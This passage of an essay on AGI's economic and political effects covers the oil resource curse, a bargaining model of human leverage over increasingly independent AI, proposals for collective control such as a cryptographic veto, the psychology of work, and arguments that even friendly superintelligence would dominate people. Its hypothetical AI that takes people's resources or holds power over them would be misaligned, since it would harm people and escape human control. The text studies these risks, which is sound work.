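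Research on oil supports part of the comparison. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) finds strong evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments survive. It cites an analysis that combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil had a negative effect on democracy. It adds that no country with more oil and gas income than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960.

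Haber and Menaldo made the main challenge to this finding in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They used data going back to 1800 and found no systematic resource curse. In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Andersen and Ross examined the same data and argued that the effect began only around 1980. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil production became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democratic at more than twice the rate of those with it.

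Andersen and Ross attribute the change to a shift in who received the profits from oil. Foreign companies kept most of them until the 1970s, when governments took over the industry. If this explanation is right, AI would have a similar effect mainly where governments collect the income from it. This is a problem for redistribution, because a government has to collect that income before it can share it out.

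The evidence about existing democracies is much weaker. Ross describes some studies that find oil makes them more stable and others that find no such effect. A smaller group of studies suggests that oil stabilises rich democracies with strong institutions but damages poorer or weaker ones. Research within countries, including the United States, finds that windfalls keep local politicians in office longer. The oil record therefore gives more reason to fear that AI revenue would entrench dictators than that it would overthrow democracies.

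An experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia directly tested whether taxation makes citizens more vigilant. Villagers in the taxation group monitored public officials more closely, while those in the windfall group did not. This supports the idea that people watch a government more carefully when it spends their own money. But *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2018) reports considerable disagreement about how resource wealth causes the problems that researchers associate with it.

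Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse. It was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. But most Norwegian adults have jobs, and most of the government's revenue comes from sources other than oil. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can manage a windfall well while it still needs its workers, but no country has tested what happens when it no longer needs them.

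Alaska shows how a payment can shrink even when the recipients can vote. The state has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. Its constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, vetoed about half of that year's payment because the state had a large deficit, and Alaska's supreme court upheld the cut. In 2018 voters elected a governor who had promised to restore the full dividend, but the state has continued to pay less than the old formula would give. Alaskans still receive some dividend every year.

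Dictatorships with similar amounts of oil treat their people very differently. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2024) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers of oil states provide generous welfare when they face a serious threat of subversion, as Oman's did in the 1960s and 1970s. On this account, people who contributed little to the state's revenue got support because they could endanger the regime. Automated police and soldiers might remove that leverage too.

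Rulers can also take benefits back. When uprisings spread through the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia announced more than $100 billion of new spending. Later in the decade, Gulf monarchies cut energy subsidies and raised taxes, which scholars had long thought they could not do safely. Rice University's *Mideast energy subsidy reforms succeed against the odds* (2019) describes energy specialist Jim Krane's research on these reforms.

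*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI tokens, says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is plainly untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman. It more sensibly recommends that governments should pass such a tax before they lose the incentive to do so. But a later government could repeal the law, so it is more likely to last if it also leaves people with some power to defend it.

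### Mohseni's bargaining model

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) examines how much leverage people would need. He models people and AI systems as two parties dividing a fixed stock of resources, such as land, energy and materials. He assumes the AI acts as if it pursues some goal, and makes no claim about whether it has experiences.

People receive a share x of the resources, and their wellbeing is

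u = 1 − e^(−sx)

where s is how productive resources are in their hands. Before AI, people have everything and s is 1. With AI, they are as well off as before when sx = 1, so they need a share of 1/s. If AI makes resources ten times as productive, people need only a tenth of them.

The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its full productivity that it keeps without human help. At 0, it can do nothing without people, and at 1, it doesn't need them at all. Human workers and institutions also need some minimum share, m, to keep functioning. If the AI doesn't care about people, both sides can gain from exchange only if

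θ < 1 − max(m, 1/s)

Suppose people need 5 per cent of the resources to keep working (m) and 10 per cent to be as well off as before (s). The larger figure sets the limit, so exchange can protect them only while the AI's independence is below 0.9. In the table, the AI could produce 100 if it had all the resources and people's full cooperation.

| AI's independence | What it can produce alone | Largest share worth giving people | What that share is worth, compared with before AI |
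|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 60 | 40% | 4 times as much |
| 0.88 | 88 | 12% | 1.2 times as much |
| 0.94 | 94 | 6% | 0.6 times as much |
| 1.00 | 100 | 0% | nothing |

The condition does not depend on the AI's capability. An AI that is twice as capable produces twice as much both with people's help and without it, so the largest share worth offering them stays the same.

The table shows only the most that people could get. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, and people would lose most of what they have if talks broke down, they get only the 5 per cent that keeps them working. That is half of what they had before, and it could happen even while the AI depends on them completely. Comparative advantage would not prevent this, because it does not make what people offer worth as much as they need.

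People might also have leverage because they could do damage. Once the AI is fully independent, leaving them a tenth of the resources costs it 10 of its 100 units of output. An AI that doesn't care about people will accept that loss only if refusing would cost it more. They must therefore be able to destroy over a tenth of its potential output. If γ is the fraction they could destroy, the two kinds of leverage add up, and people need

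1/s < 1 − θ + γ

At an independence of 0.94, for example, they would have to be able to destroy more than 4 per cent.

This kind of leverage can fade even if people keep every weapon they have. If they can always destroy 20 units of output, they can destroy a fifth of it when output is 100, but only 2 per cent when it is 1,000. Being able to destroy 2 per cent could still be enough if resources had meanwhile become a hundred times as productive in people's hands, because they would then need only 1 per cent. Mohseni doubts that such gains would continue indefinitely, since people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce the amounts only so far.

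If AI is a perfectly obedient tool with no goals of its own, the rest of the population is bargaining with the people who control it. The same conditions then apply to how much those owners depend on everyone else. Alignment in the narrow sense, where a system does what its owner wants, does not protect other people from the owner.

People who do have something to withhold may still get little for it. Mohseni shows that if several similar groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have had without an agreement. Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts avoid this by bargaining through one union. In a computed example, a small elite controls the AI's essential inputs, such as chips. Even with no goodwill from the AI, the elite stays at least as well off as before until the AI's independence reaches 0.92. To do the same, the rest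 of the population needs the AI to care about them a great deal when its independence is only 0.5. Limits on chips might therefore mainly protect whoever controls them.

Mohseni assumes rather than derives that AI will become more independent of people, and his figures depend on the numbers he chooses. The more general result is that a better AI need not weaken people's bargaining position if it still depends on them, but an independent one may, even if it makes everyone's resources more productive.

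### Ways to keep some leverage

*The benevolence of the butcher* considers five possible solutions and finds none fully satisfactory. One is to make AGI autonomous and distributed so that no group controls it. Nobody could then cut off the rest of humanity by owning all the machines, but people would have to trust the AI itself. The paper suggests that this might be the surest protection if it could be done safely, but that it would create many other problems.

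Another option is to build AGI without capable robots. People would still grow the food and mine the metals, so owners would need them. The author finds it ironic that automation might send people back to the fields, and doubts that a society unable to stop itself from building AGI would refrain from building robots. Like a law that reserves deliveries for people, a ban on such robots would become more expensive as AI improved, so the temptation to repeal it would grow.

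People could also supply the judgements that keep AI aligned, for example by rating its answers. But most adults can rate an answer, so by Mohseni's reasoning about competing suppliers, raters would earn little unless they bargained together.

The author's preferred option is to keep AI from acting on its own, so that people always direct it and make the important choices. But the author finds it hard to see how such a restriction would last. The restriction also doesn't settle which people would make the choices. If only owners directed the machines, everyone else would be in much the same position as before.

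The most original proposal would give the public a collective veto. The author says shares in AI companies are "just pieces of paper" if a handful of people control the machines. Each person would instead hold part of a cryptographic key, and the AI would obey a command only if enough people contributed their parts. In a country of 100 million adults, the system might require 98 million parts, so any group of slightly more than 2 million people could stop the machines by withholding theirs.

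In Mohseni's terms, this would be unusually durable leverage. A refusal would stop all of the AI's output, however large it had become, whereas the damage a riot can do stays roughly the same as the economy grows. But 2 million people could also hold the other 98 million to ransom. People might sell their pieces or be forced by a government to hand them over. Nobody could approve billions of commands a day, so the veto would probably have to apply to something less frequent, such as a monthly renewal of the machines' permission to run. Someone would also have to stop the owners from building machines without the lock. The author adds that the scheme would probably work only within one country, leaving foreigners without a veto.

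In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a legal requirement that AI agents operate through registered companies run by AI and owned by identifiable people. Critics might worry that these companies would come to control much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that the gains from automation will go somewhere in any case, and that a government could tax and redistribute the companies' assets. Registration would help the tax office find the money, but the government would still need a reason to spend it on people who could do nothing for the government.

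All of these arrangements are easier to set up early. Mohseni analyses a two-period case in which people can stop the development of more independent AI only after the first period. If nobody can make a binding promise about the second period, and people expect worse terms then, they are better off stopping development. They may stop even when continuing could have made both sides richer. This is a rational case for not building AGI, but it no longer applies if the stronger side can bind itself in advance.

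### Support for people who have no leverage

Pensioners and severely disabled people seem to be counterexamples to this argument, because rich countries have supported them for decades even though they do little or no paid work and could not win a fight with the state.

People who do not work keep their income and rights partly because they have allies with leverage. Pensioners vote, workers expect to grow old, and many employees would be furious if the government abandoned a disabled brother. With AGI, those allies would all lose their leverage at the same time. But taxpayers also support strangers because they think it would be wrong not to, and AGI would not remove that motive.

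Economic growth could make it very cheap for the owners of wealth to support people whose work is not needed. Replacing all of today's wages would take about 30 per cent of output if output doubled, but only 0.6 per cent if it grew a hundredfold. Rich countries already give a fraction of one per cent of their income in foreign aid, mostly to people with little leverage over them. Very rich owners could therefore plausibly give enough to keep everyone else at today's standard of living. However, the recipients would have a tiny share of the economy and probably little say in how it developed.

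Competition might gradually favour owners who give less. Mohseni shows that AI variants which leave nothing to people spread at the expense of more generous ones unless the expected penalty is at least as large as the share they withhold. The same applies to owners who reinvest what they keep. If capital earns 10 per cent a year and one owner gives away a tenth of the return, an owner who starts with the same wealth and gives nothing will have about 60 per cent more after fifty years. If the generous owner gives away only 0.6 per cent of the return, the gap is about 3 per cent. A tax enforced on both owners would remove the gap.

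The economist Robin Hanson trusts law more than generosity. He thinks the most important thing is a law that all parties accept, under which people could live on retirement income from what they own. Even powerful owners have good reason to respect such a law, because they need protection from one another. A court that let one owner seize a pensioner's shares might later let a rival seize that owner's. But governments have often protected some groups' property while taking that of others, and property law does not help people who own nothing.

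Mohseni replies that any law needs an enforcer. If ordinary people could no longer resist, the law would depend on the goodwill of whoever enforced it, or on constraints inside the AI. Elections would depend on the same things. Today, a president who ignores an election needs thousands of officials and soldiers to cooperate, and some may refuse, but a president with automated forces might need only the access codes. Developers could instead build police and military AI to refuse unlawful orders, including the president's. This would align the AI with the law rather than with the user, and it could protect people who had no other leverage.

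Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, argues that an AI which no longer needs people has less reason to harm them. A plantation owner who needs labour has a motive for coercion that the owner of a robot farm lacks. Mohseni agrees that people keep what they had if the AI can get everything it wants without taking anything from them. He also agrees that they would take little to satisfy if they cared only about consumption and the AI's goal had a limit. But an AI or an owner with unlimited ambitions would want their land and energy, and could get these without violence, by outbidding them. Barnett's argument is therefore more reassuring for people who own a farm than for tenants who have lost their wages.

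### Who controls AI when labour loses its value

If AI can do all human work, including the work of soldiers and police, people gain nothing by refusing to work. This loss of leverage follows from the ability itself, but whether people also lose their income and rights depends on who owns and controls the machines, what those people want, and whether anyone else can stop them. A democracy might protect its citizens' income and rights for a very long time if ownership were spread widely among them and its automated soldiers and police obeyed the courts. This seems feasible for some countries, so the loss of income and rights is not intrinsic to AI in the strict sense.

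The case that people could keep their income and rights is weaker where a small group already holds power. Evidence from oil-rich countries suggests that a dictator with large AI revenues would be harder to remove, and the dictator might pay people generously without giving them any rights. People in countries that own no AI would depend on foreign governments they cannot vote for or against. It is hard to name an arrangement that would be both feasible and secure for them.

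Even in a strong democracy, the danger would be serious because a mistake might be impossible to reverse. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) treats the collapse of democratic and egalitarian institutions after AGI as an unlikely but very damaging outcome, or tail risk. That seems reasonable for countries with strong institutions, but a small yearly chance adds up if people can never regain what they lose. At half a per cent a year, the chance of collapse within a century is about 39 per cent (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰).

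Timing therefore matters, because people have the leverage to secure some control over AI only while employers and armies still need them. After that, they would have to ask for it as a favour. A pause long enough to build and test such controls could address this harm without a decision never to build AGI. But if later rulers could remove any controls a country built, not building AGI would be the safer way for its people to keep the leverage they already have.

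## What paid work provides besides income

Suppose AI does all the useful work in a country that has solved the problems of income and power by giving everyone a generous payment that no government can withdraw. Geoffrey Hinton's complaint that a basic income would not deal with human dignity would still apply. Whether he is right depends on what people get from their jobs besides pay, and whether they could get it another way.

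### Marienthal and Jahoda's five functions

In the early 1930s, the social psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village that depended on one textile factory until it closed in the Great Depression. The closure left the villagers with plenty of free time. According to *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (Paul, Scholl and colleagues, 2023), Jahoda came to see this time as a "tragic gift" because people's days became chaotic and they wasted them.

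Jahoda later argued that employment has one obvious function, which is to earn money, and five "latent" functions that nobody intends:

- Time structure: a job divides up the day, the week and the year.
- Social contact: workers regularly meet people from outside their families.
- Shared purpose: workers feel useful to others and take part in something larger than their own lives.
- Status: other people respect someone with a job more than someone who is unemployed.
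- Activity: a job sets goals that get people moving when they might otherwise be idle.

She accepted that hobbies and voluntary work also provide some of these things, but thought they rarely provide enough to replace a job. If she was right, people with a basic income and no job would be short of all five.

Paul and colleagues combined the results of 106 studies to test this. The first two columns of the table give gaps in standard deviations. A gap of 1 would mean that the average person without a job scored lower than about 84 per cent of people with one. The last column shows how strongly each function predicts mental health when the others stay the same.

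| | Gap between employed and unemployed people | Gap between employed and retired people | Link with mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Money | 0.73 | no clear gap | 0.20 |
| Time structure | 0.59 | no clear gap | 0.15 |
| Activity | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Shared purpose | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Social contact | 0.39 | 1.05 | 0.05 |

Multiplying each gap in the first column by its link with mental health gives a rough idea of what matters most to unemployed people. Money and status make up nearly 60 per cent of the total, time structure and purpose about a third, and contact and activity less than a tenth. This calculation treats correlations as causes, but depressed people may lose jobs more easily and see less purpose in whatever they do. If the proportions are roughly right, though, much of the harm comes from things that a society without work could change.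 It could replace the money, and the status of people without jobs depends on what others think of them.

### Jobs compared with the same amount of cash

The most direct way to separate the effects of work from those of income is to give some people a job and others the same income without one. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) did this with Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh, who had fled Myanmar and could not legally take formal jobs.

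The researchers randomly divided 745 adults into three groups for about two months. The control group received 50 taka (about $0.60) a week for answering surveys. The cash group received 450 taka a week, more than twice the average refugee's savings. The work group earned 150 taka a day and worked three days a week on average, so they also received about 450 taka a week. Their job was to record, four times each working day, what neighbours of their own sex were doing. They were told that this information would help improve aid organisations' services.

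The job improved people's wellbeing much more than the cash did, and 66 per cent of the workers were willing to give up cash payments to keep working for free for a time. Harvard Kennedy School's *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* summarises the experiment and reports that the job raised an index of seven measures, including depression, stress and self-worth, by 0.21 compared with the control group. Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Psychosocial Value of Employment in Refugee Camps*, based on an earlier version of the results, puts the benefit at about four times that of cash. Workers were also 21 per cent less likely to be moderately or severely depressed.

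Extra days away from work were associated with lower wellbeing and more stress, so the benefit seems to have come partly from doing the work and not only from having a job. Depression fell among men who worked but rose slightly among men who received only cash, while among women it fell moderately in both groups. This difference between men and women is easier to explain if the value of a job depends partly on what a person's community expects of them than if everyone has the same built-in need for employment.

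This is good evidence that work can provide something money does not. It is weaker evidence about a rich country with AGI, because the refugees had lost their homes and had very little else to do. Someone with a comfortable income in a peaceful city could join an orchestra or learn to sail.

### A job guarantee in the same village

Marienthal is now part of the municipality of Gramatneusiedl. From October 2020 to March 2024, the regional employment service guaranteed a job to every resident who had been out of work for at least nine months. Kasy and Lehner helped to design the scheme and evaluated it in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2025). Most participants worked for a new social enterprise, whose work included gardening, carpentry and refurbishing the local museum. Taking a job was voluntary, but nobody who received an offer after the preparatory training turned it down.

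Kasy and Lehner matched the first 62 participants in pairs and randomly chose which member of each pair would start four months earlier. In February 2021, when only the early group had started work, they measured Jahoda's functions on a scale from 0 to 1. The early group averaged 0.675 and the group still waiting averaged 0.568. The early group had been employed for only about half of the days since the programme began, so the effect on those who took a job may have been about twice as large. A year later, when everyone had joined the programme, participants scored 0.13 higher than similar unemployed people in nearby towns, though only 30 per cent of those people answered the survey.

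The experiment does not separate the effects of work from those of money, because the early group's average income was also €392 a month higher. Leaving out financial strain, one of the index's six parts, reduces the difference between the groups from 0.108 to about 0.09, so most of the improvement was in how people rated the other benefits of work. Social recognition improved most clearly. Time structure and shared purpose improved less, and those differences could be due to chance. So could the small improvements in anxiety and depression, although general wellbeing did rise. Only 43 people answered these questions, so the study could easily have missed modest effects.

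One result suggests that status depends on more than doing the work. People in the waiting group had only just begun their training, but they rated their social status 0.115 higher than unemployed people in the other towns rated theirs, and about as high as participants who had started work did. Perhaps it was enough that they and their neighbours knew a job was coming.

### More money without a change of job

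Cash trials in rich countries give people extra income and leave them free to keep working. In the largest recent American trial, run by the research group OpenResearch, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, while a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. The larger payment raised the average household's income by about 40 per cent. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the control group and spent most of that time on leisure. They reported higher wellbeing in the first year, but by the second year it had returned to the control group's level. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that stress fell at first and that mental health did not improve after the first year.

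A smaller trial in Stockton, California, was more encouraging. The 131 people who received $500 a month for two years reported less mental distress than 200 people in a control group, according to *Impact of Guaranteed Income on Health, Finances, and Agency*. The OpenResearch trial deserves more weight because it was much larger and lasted longer.

Lotteries show what larger sums do over a longer time. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed 3,362 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw and compared winners with similar players who had won less or nothing. Each $100,000 won raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, and the effect did not fade. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

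Extra money therefore seems to make people somewhat more satisfied with their lives but to have little effect on how they feel from day to day. A country could not count on doubling its basic income to make up for the loss of purpose. But these studies do not make a basic income less important, because the people in them received money on top of what they already had. A payment that replaces lost wages also protects people from poverty, and in the studies that Paul and colleagues combined, money had the strongest link with mental health.

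### How much of the harm is stigma

Nearly all these studies observe people without work in societies where most other adults have jobs. Those people lose the work itself and also live with the shame of being unemployed. If AGI put everyone out of work at once, the shame might disappear.

Retirement offers a way to tell the two apart. When a man of 63 who has been unemployed for three years retires, he still does no paid work, but nobody expects him to look for a job any more. Using German surveys that follow the same people for years, Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb found in *Changing Identity* (2014) that unemployed people become substantially more satisfied with their lives when they retire. The increase is about 0.3 points on a 0-to-10 scale, roughly twice what newlyweds experience, according to a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What happens when the unemployed retire?* (2014). In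 an earlier version of the study (2011), people who retired from a job stayed about as satisfied as before, on average.

Hetschko and colleagues attribute this to a social norm that able-bodied people of working age should have jobs, which doesn't apply to pensioners. It may also be that a pension feels more secure than unemployment benefit, or that retired people no longer have to send out applications that fail. But neither insecure benefits nor failed applications would exist in a country that paid everyone a reliable income and had no jobs to apply for.

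This account fits the table, where retired people report much less contact and activity than employed people, but only slightly less status. *The need for work*, a survey of 998 Germans, found no significant difference in status between employees and people outside the labour force, such as students and pensioners. People without a job can evidently keep others' respect if others accept their reason for not having one.

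Unemployment also affects how people judge their lives more than how they feel from hour to hour. In *Happiness, Work, and Identity* (2021), Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb use this difference to compare the loss of identity with the loss of contacts and routine. If empty, lonely days were the main problem, we would expect unemployed people to feel worse during those days. A damaged sense of identity would show up mostly when a researcher asks them to assess their lives as a whole.

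Some evidence counts against the stigma explanation. If stigma were the main cause of the harm, unemployment should hurt less where it is common, but Hajdu (2020) did not find this in the European Social Survey. He points out that jobs are also harder to find in such places, which makes unemployment worse, and that the unemployment rate is a poor measure of how strongly people believe in working. Roex and Rözer (2017), in *The Social Norm to Work*, start from the more direct idea that people without jobs are worse off in countries where the norm to work is stronger.

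Stigma does not easily explain the apathy in Marienthal, where most of the villagers lost their jobs together. It explains the results from the refugee camps even less well, since having no job was normal there and work still improved the men's mental health. However, the villagers' desperate poverty may have contributed to their apathy, and both groups had grown up in places where adults worked. A few years of shared unemployment may be too short to change what people expect of themselves.

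No one has yet studied a modern society where hardly anyone has to work, so it is unclear whether people there would do better or worse than today's pensioners. They might do better because their friends would have free time too. But a retired nurse can look back on forty years of useful work, and many of her friends may be former colleagues, so a twenty-year-old who would never have either might do worse than she does.

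### Sharing out a few hours of work

If work provides something that nothing else replaces, people may need only a little work to get it. *A shorter working week for everyone*, by Kamerāde, Wang and colleagues, used surveys of 84,993 people in the United Kingdom from 2009 to 2018, many of whom moved in or out of work. Unemployed men's mental health improved by 1.11 points on a scale from 0 to 36 after they started working eight hours a week or less, and women's improved by 0.93 points. For most groups, working longer hours brought little further benefit. The exception was men who had been outside the labour force, for example because of illness, whose mental health did not clearly improve until they worked more than 32 hours a week.

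These comparisons follow the same people over time, so lasting differences between people cannot explain the results. But someone might take a small job because they were already starting to feel better. And a person who works one day a week may gain mainly because others no longer think of them as unemployed.

In a University of Cambridge article on the research, Kamerāde concludes that if AI leaves too few full-time jobs, countries should share out the remaining hours so that everyone gets the mental health benefits. If AI took over four-fifths of today's work, people who now work 40 hours a week could each still have eight. With AGI, though, the remaining fifth would exist only because a government or customers insisted on human workers. The British data don't show whether a day's work still helps when the worker knows that a machine could have done it better.

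The same doubt applies to guaranteed jobs of the kind Gene Sperling favours. An experiment could test it by giving two groups the same job and truthfully telling one group that software would do the work just as well. If both groups benefited equally, purpose would matter less than routine and recognition, which would be easier to arrange.

### When no one needs human work

Losing a job differs from losing all usefulness. Most workers today are replaceable as individuals. If a bus driver resigns, the company hires another and the passengers barely notice. But somebody has to drive the bus, and the driver can take pride in being the one who does. With AGI, no person would have to drive it, so drivers would lose that reason for pride.

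Changing social norms could greatly help people who have lost only their jobs. Schools could stop preparing children for careers, and strangers could stop asking each other what they do for a living. But neither changing attitudes nor sharing the wealth would make human work necessary again.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes shallow redundancy from deep redundancy. In shallow redundancy, machines have taken over paid work, but people still have reasons to make an effort in their own time, such as exercising to stay fit or studying to understand something. Deep redundancy would come with far more advanced technology, when a pill could keep people fit and a machine could put knowledge straight into their brains. People could still go running, but they would no longer need to do it for their health.

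AGI by itself implies only that nobody would need our work. Many of our efforts would still make a difference to our own lives. AGI might eventually make those efforts unnecessary too, for example by inventing a pill that teaches Greek, but until then a person who wanted to learn the language would still have to study.

### Games and achievement

The philosopher John Danaher welcomes the end of paid work. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he argues that employment is bad for many people because it puts them under an employer's power, pays unfairly and takes over the rest of their lives. Any loss of purpose has to be weighed against these drawbacks, and some workers, such as a cleaner with a bad back, may be delighted that their work is no longer needed.

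Danaher worries more about what happens outside work. If machines also make the scientific discoveries and solve the world's moral and political problems, people lose the connection between their own efforts and anything important. He favours what he calls a virtual utopia, in which people devote themselves to games in a very broad sense. These could include sport, crafts and any other pursuit where the difficulty is part of the point, and they do not require headsets or computer simulations.

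He builds on Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole by hand but accepts rules that forbid it. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Suits imagines a world where people can have anything on demand. A man who builds a house by hand in that world is in effect playing a game, since he could have had the house without the work.

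Chess gives some support to the idea that an activity can remain worthwhile after machines surpass people at it. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and phones now play far better than any person, but millions of people still play and care deeply about winning. Chess kept its value because people play for the game itself rather than for anything it produces.

Games may not be able to replace every kind of achievement. Suppose a doctor spends ten years finding a cure and a climber spends ten years preparing to climb a mountain. Both may show the same skill and persistence, but the doctor also saves lives. With AGI, people could still have the climber's kind of achievement, but they could have the doctor's only if AGI were not used to find cures, which would mean letting patients suffer so that a researcher could feel useful. Suits himself suspected that many people would find life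 not worth living if they believed they were only playing games.

How serious this loss is depends on how many people have such achievements now. Few people will cure a disease, and plenty of people already care more about their football team than about their job. But many ordinary workers contribute modestly to something important. A hospital porter helps people get well, and could not get the same satisfaction from playing a game about hospitals.

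### Care and community

Some things are valuable partly because of who does them. A father who wants his daughter to visit will not be content if she sends a robot, even a kinder and funnier one. Bostrom makes a similar point about purpose. If someone you love wants you to do something yourself, no machine can do it for you. He thinks traditions could work the same way, for example if honouring the dead requires their descendants to perform the ritual.

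AGI's ability to do all human work does not imply that people would stop needing one another. Even if it can do everything a nurse does, it cannot be the patient's sister. But people's tastes might change. If AI companions are always patient and never too busy, a father may come to care less whether his daughter visits. That harm would come from how people use AI, and they could limit it, for example by keeping companion programs away from children.

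Care and friendship are also much less evenly spread than jobs. A shy man with no family can get a job in a warehouse, where somebody will notice if he doesn't turn up, even if his colleagues don't like him. No government can guarantee that someone will love him, but it could pay for choirs, sports clubs and volunteer groups that anyone may join, and these could provide regular contact and a timetable. They would probably suit sociable people best, and the people who rely most on work for company may be the least likely to join.

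Purpose is the hardest of Jahoda's functions to replace fully. Once AI can produce the same results without us, people can no longer know that their work is necessary for results that matter to strangers. This loss comes closer to being intrinsic in the strict sense than the loss of income or status, because it follows from what AI can do under any system of ownership or law. But it harms only people who value being necessary. Bostrom thinks that a life with less purpose could still be better overall if it contained far more pleasure and beauty.

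### Bryson's objection to basic income

Joanna Bryson, who teaches the governance of AI at the Hertie School in Berlin, thinks being needed also makes people safer. In *Basic Income Is Posthumanist* (2025), she argues, as she had earlier to members of the British Parliament, that people like to earn money and to pay others partly because it creates ties of dependence, and "it improves our security because people depend on us." If governments disconnect people from the economy and simply pay them, she warns, "We make them expendable, at least in the eyes of tyrants." The state could also stop the payments if it decided it could no longer afford everyone.

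Her objection connects the psychological loss to the loss of leverage. On this view, the comfort people take in being needed is partly a habit left over from an age of scarcity, but it also reflects fairly accurately how secure they are. Teaching people to feel content without work would then relieve their distress but also remove a warning that they had become less secure.

Bryson also suspects that enthusiasts for rapid AI development support basic income because they don't think most people's efforts are worth much. But many supporters of basic income want it for the opposite reason, so that people can study, care for relatives or start a business. A payment also does not have to cut people off from the economy, since recipients in the OpenResearch trial reduced their working time only slightly.

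She would rather raise the minimum wage and enforce decent working conditions, so that more people have money to hire one another. This could preserve the ties she values while employers still need workers. It would not once AI could do the jobs, because a higher minimum wage would give employers another reason to use AI. People would then be expendable to employers with or without a basic income, and withholding it would only make them poor as well. Her argument is therefore more persuasive against giving up on employment early than against basic income after AGI. It also gives people who want to remain necessary a reason to oppose building AGI.

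## Whether people can be free under a benevolent superintelligence

Joanna Bryson worries about tyrants who no longer need anyone. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) that people would lose their freedom even to a ruler that wished them well. He starts from a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that once computers got control, people would survive only as long as the machines allowed it, and that with luck "they might decide to keep us as pets". Many researchers have since tried to work out how to make a superintelligence friendly, meaning that it would care about people's interests. Sparrow thinks this misses the point, because people would still be under its control, as pets are under the control of even a kind owner.

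His claim is bolder than the claims about unemployment. Whether people lose their income along with their jobs depends on taxes and ownership, which a country can change. But if being at the mercy of an irresistible power is by definition a loss of freedom, no tax or law could prevent that loss once such a power existed.

### Freedom as having no master

Sparrow takes his idea of freedom from Philip Pettit, a political philosopher at Princeton. Pettit calls it republican, after the ancient Roman republic, where a free person was someone without a master. On the more familiar view, people are free as long as nobody interferes with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes a slave who gradually learns his master's moods and so gets into trouble less often. If freedom is the absence of interference, he becomes freer as he learns. Republicans find this absurd,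 since his master could still whip him at any time.

Pettit calls the slave's condition domination. His 1997 account sets three conditions for one party to dominate another:

1. The first party is able to interfere with the second.
2. Its power to do so is arbitrary.
3. The power extends to at least some of the choices open to the second party.

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, counts threats, penalties, manipulation and lies about a person's options as interference, as well as force. The choices that matter most are those a person needs for a decent life in their society, such as where to live, what to say and how to run their own affairs.

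Interference is "arbitrary" in this sense if the person affected has no control over it, whether or not it is random. Suppose Andrea gives Bob the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only on a day's notice, however much she begs. If she asks for it the same night and Bob refuses, he interferes with her choice, but he does so on her instructions, so he does not dominate her.

Kindness makes interference less likely but doesn't remove the power to interfere. Pettit mentions Torvald, the husband in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. Law and custom gave him power over his wife, Nora, so however much goodwill he had, she could do as she liked only while he allowed it.

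Governments also interfere with people, by taxing and imprisoning them. Pettit thinks they can do this without becoming masters if citizens can effectively contest their decisions in elections, in the courts and in the streets. Someone who finds a new prison next to her house should have good reason to think that she was unlucky, not that officials targeted her. Sparrow stresses that citizens must be able to make a government give way when it fails to persuade them, not just listen to their complaints. Their ultimate check on it is that they could overthrow it.

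Pettit's "eyeball test" is whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Sparrow doubts that anyone could do this with a superintelligence. People would work to please it, as dogs work to please their owners, and would find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it might respond.

### Luck's numbered version

Morgan Luck, a philosopher at Charles Sturt University in Australia, sets out the argument in steps so that he can attack it. Slightly reworded, the version that Luck (2024) gives in *Freedom, AI and God* runs:

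1. People should want to be free.
2. If people should want freedom, they should not want to be dominated.
3. If they should not want to be dominated, they should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.
4. So people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Sparrow concludes that concern for freedom gives us strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence. Luck explains the logic by comparing it to air travel. People board planes despite the risk of a crash because they expect to arrive safely, but nobody would board if the best possible outcome were a hijacking that everyone survived after a few terrible days. Likewise, if the best outcome superintelligence offers is that we become pets, and that outcome is bad, we can refuse to build it without calculating the odds.

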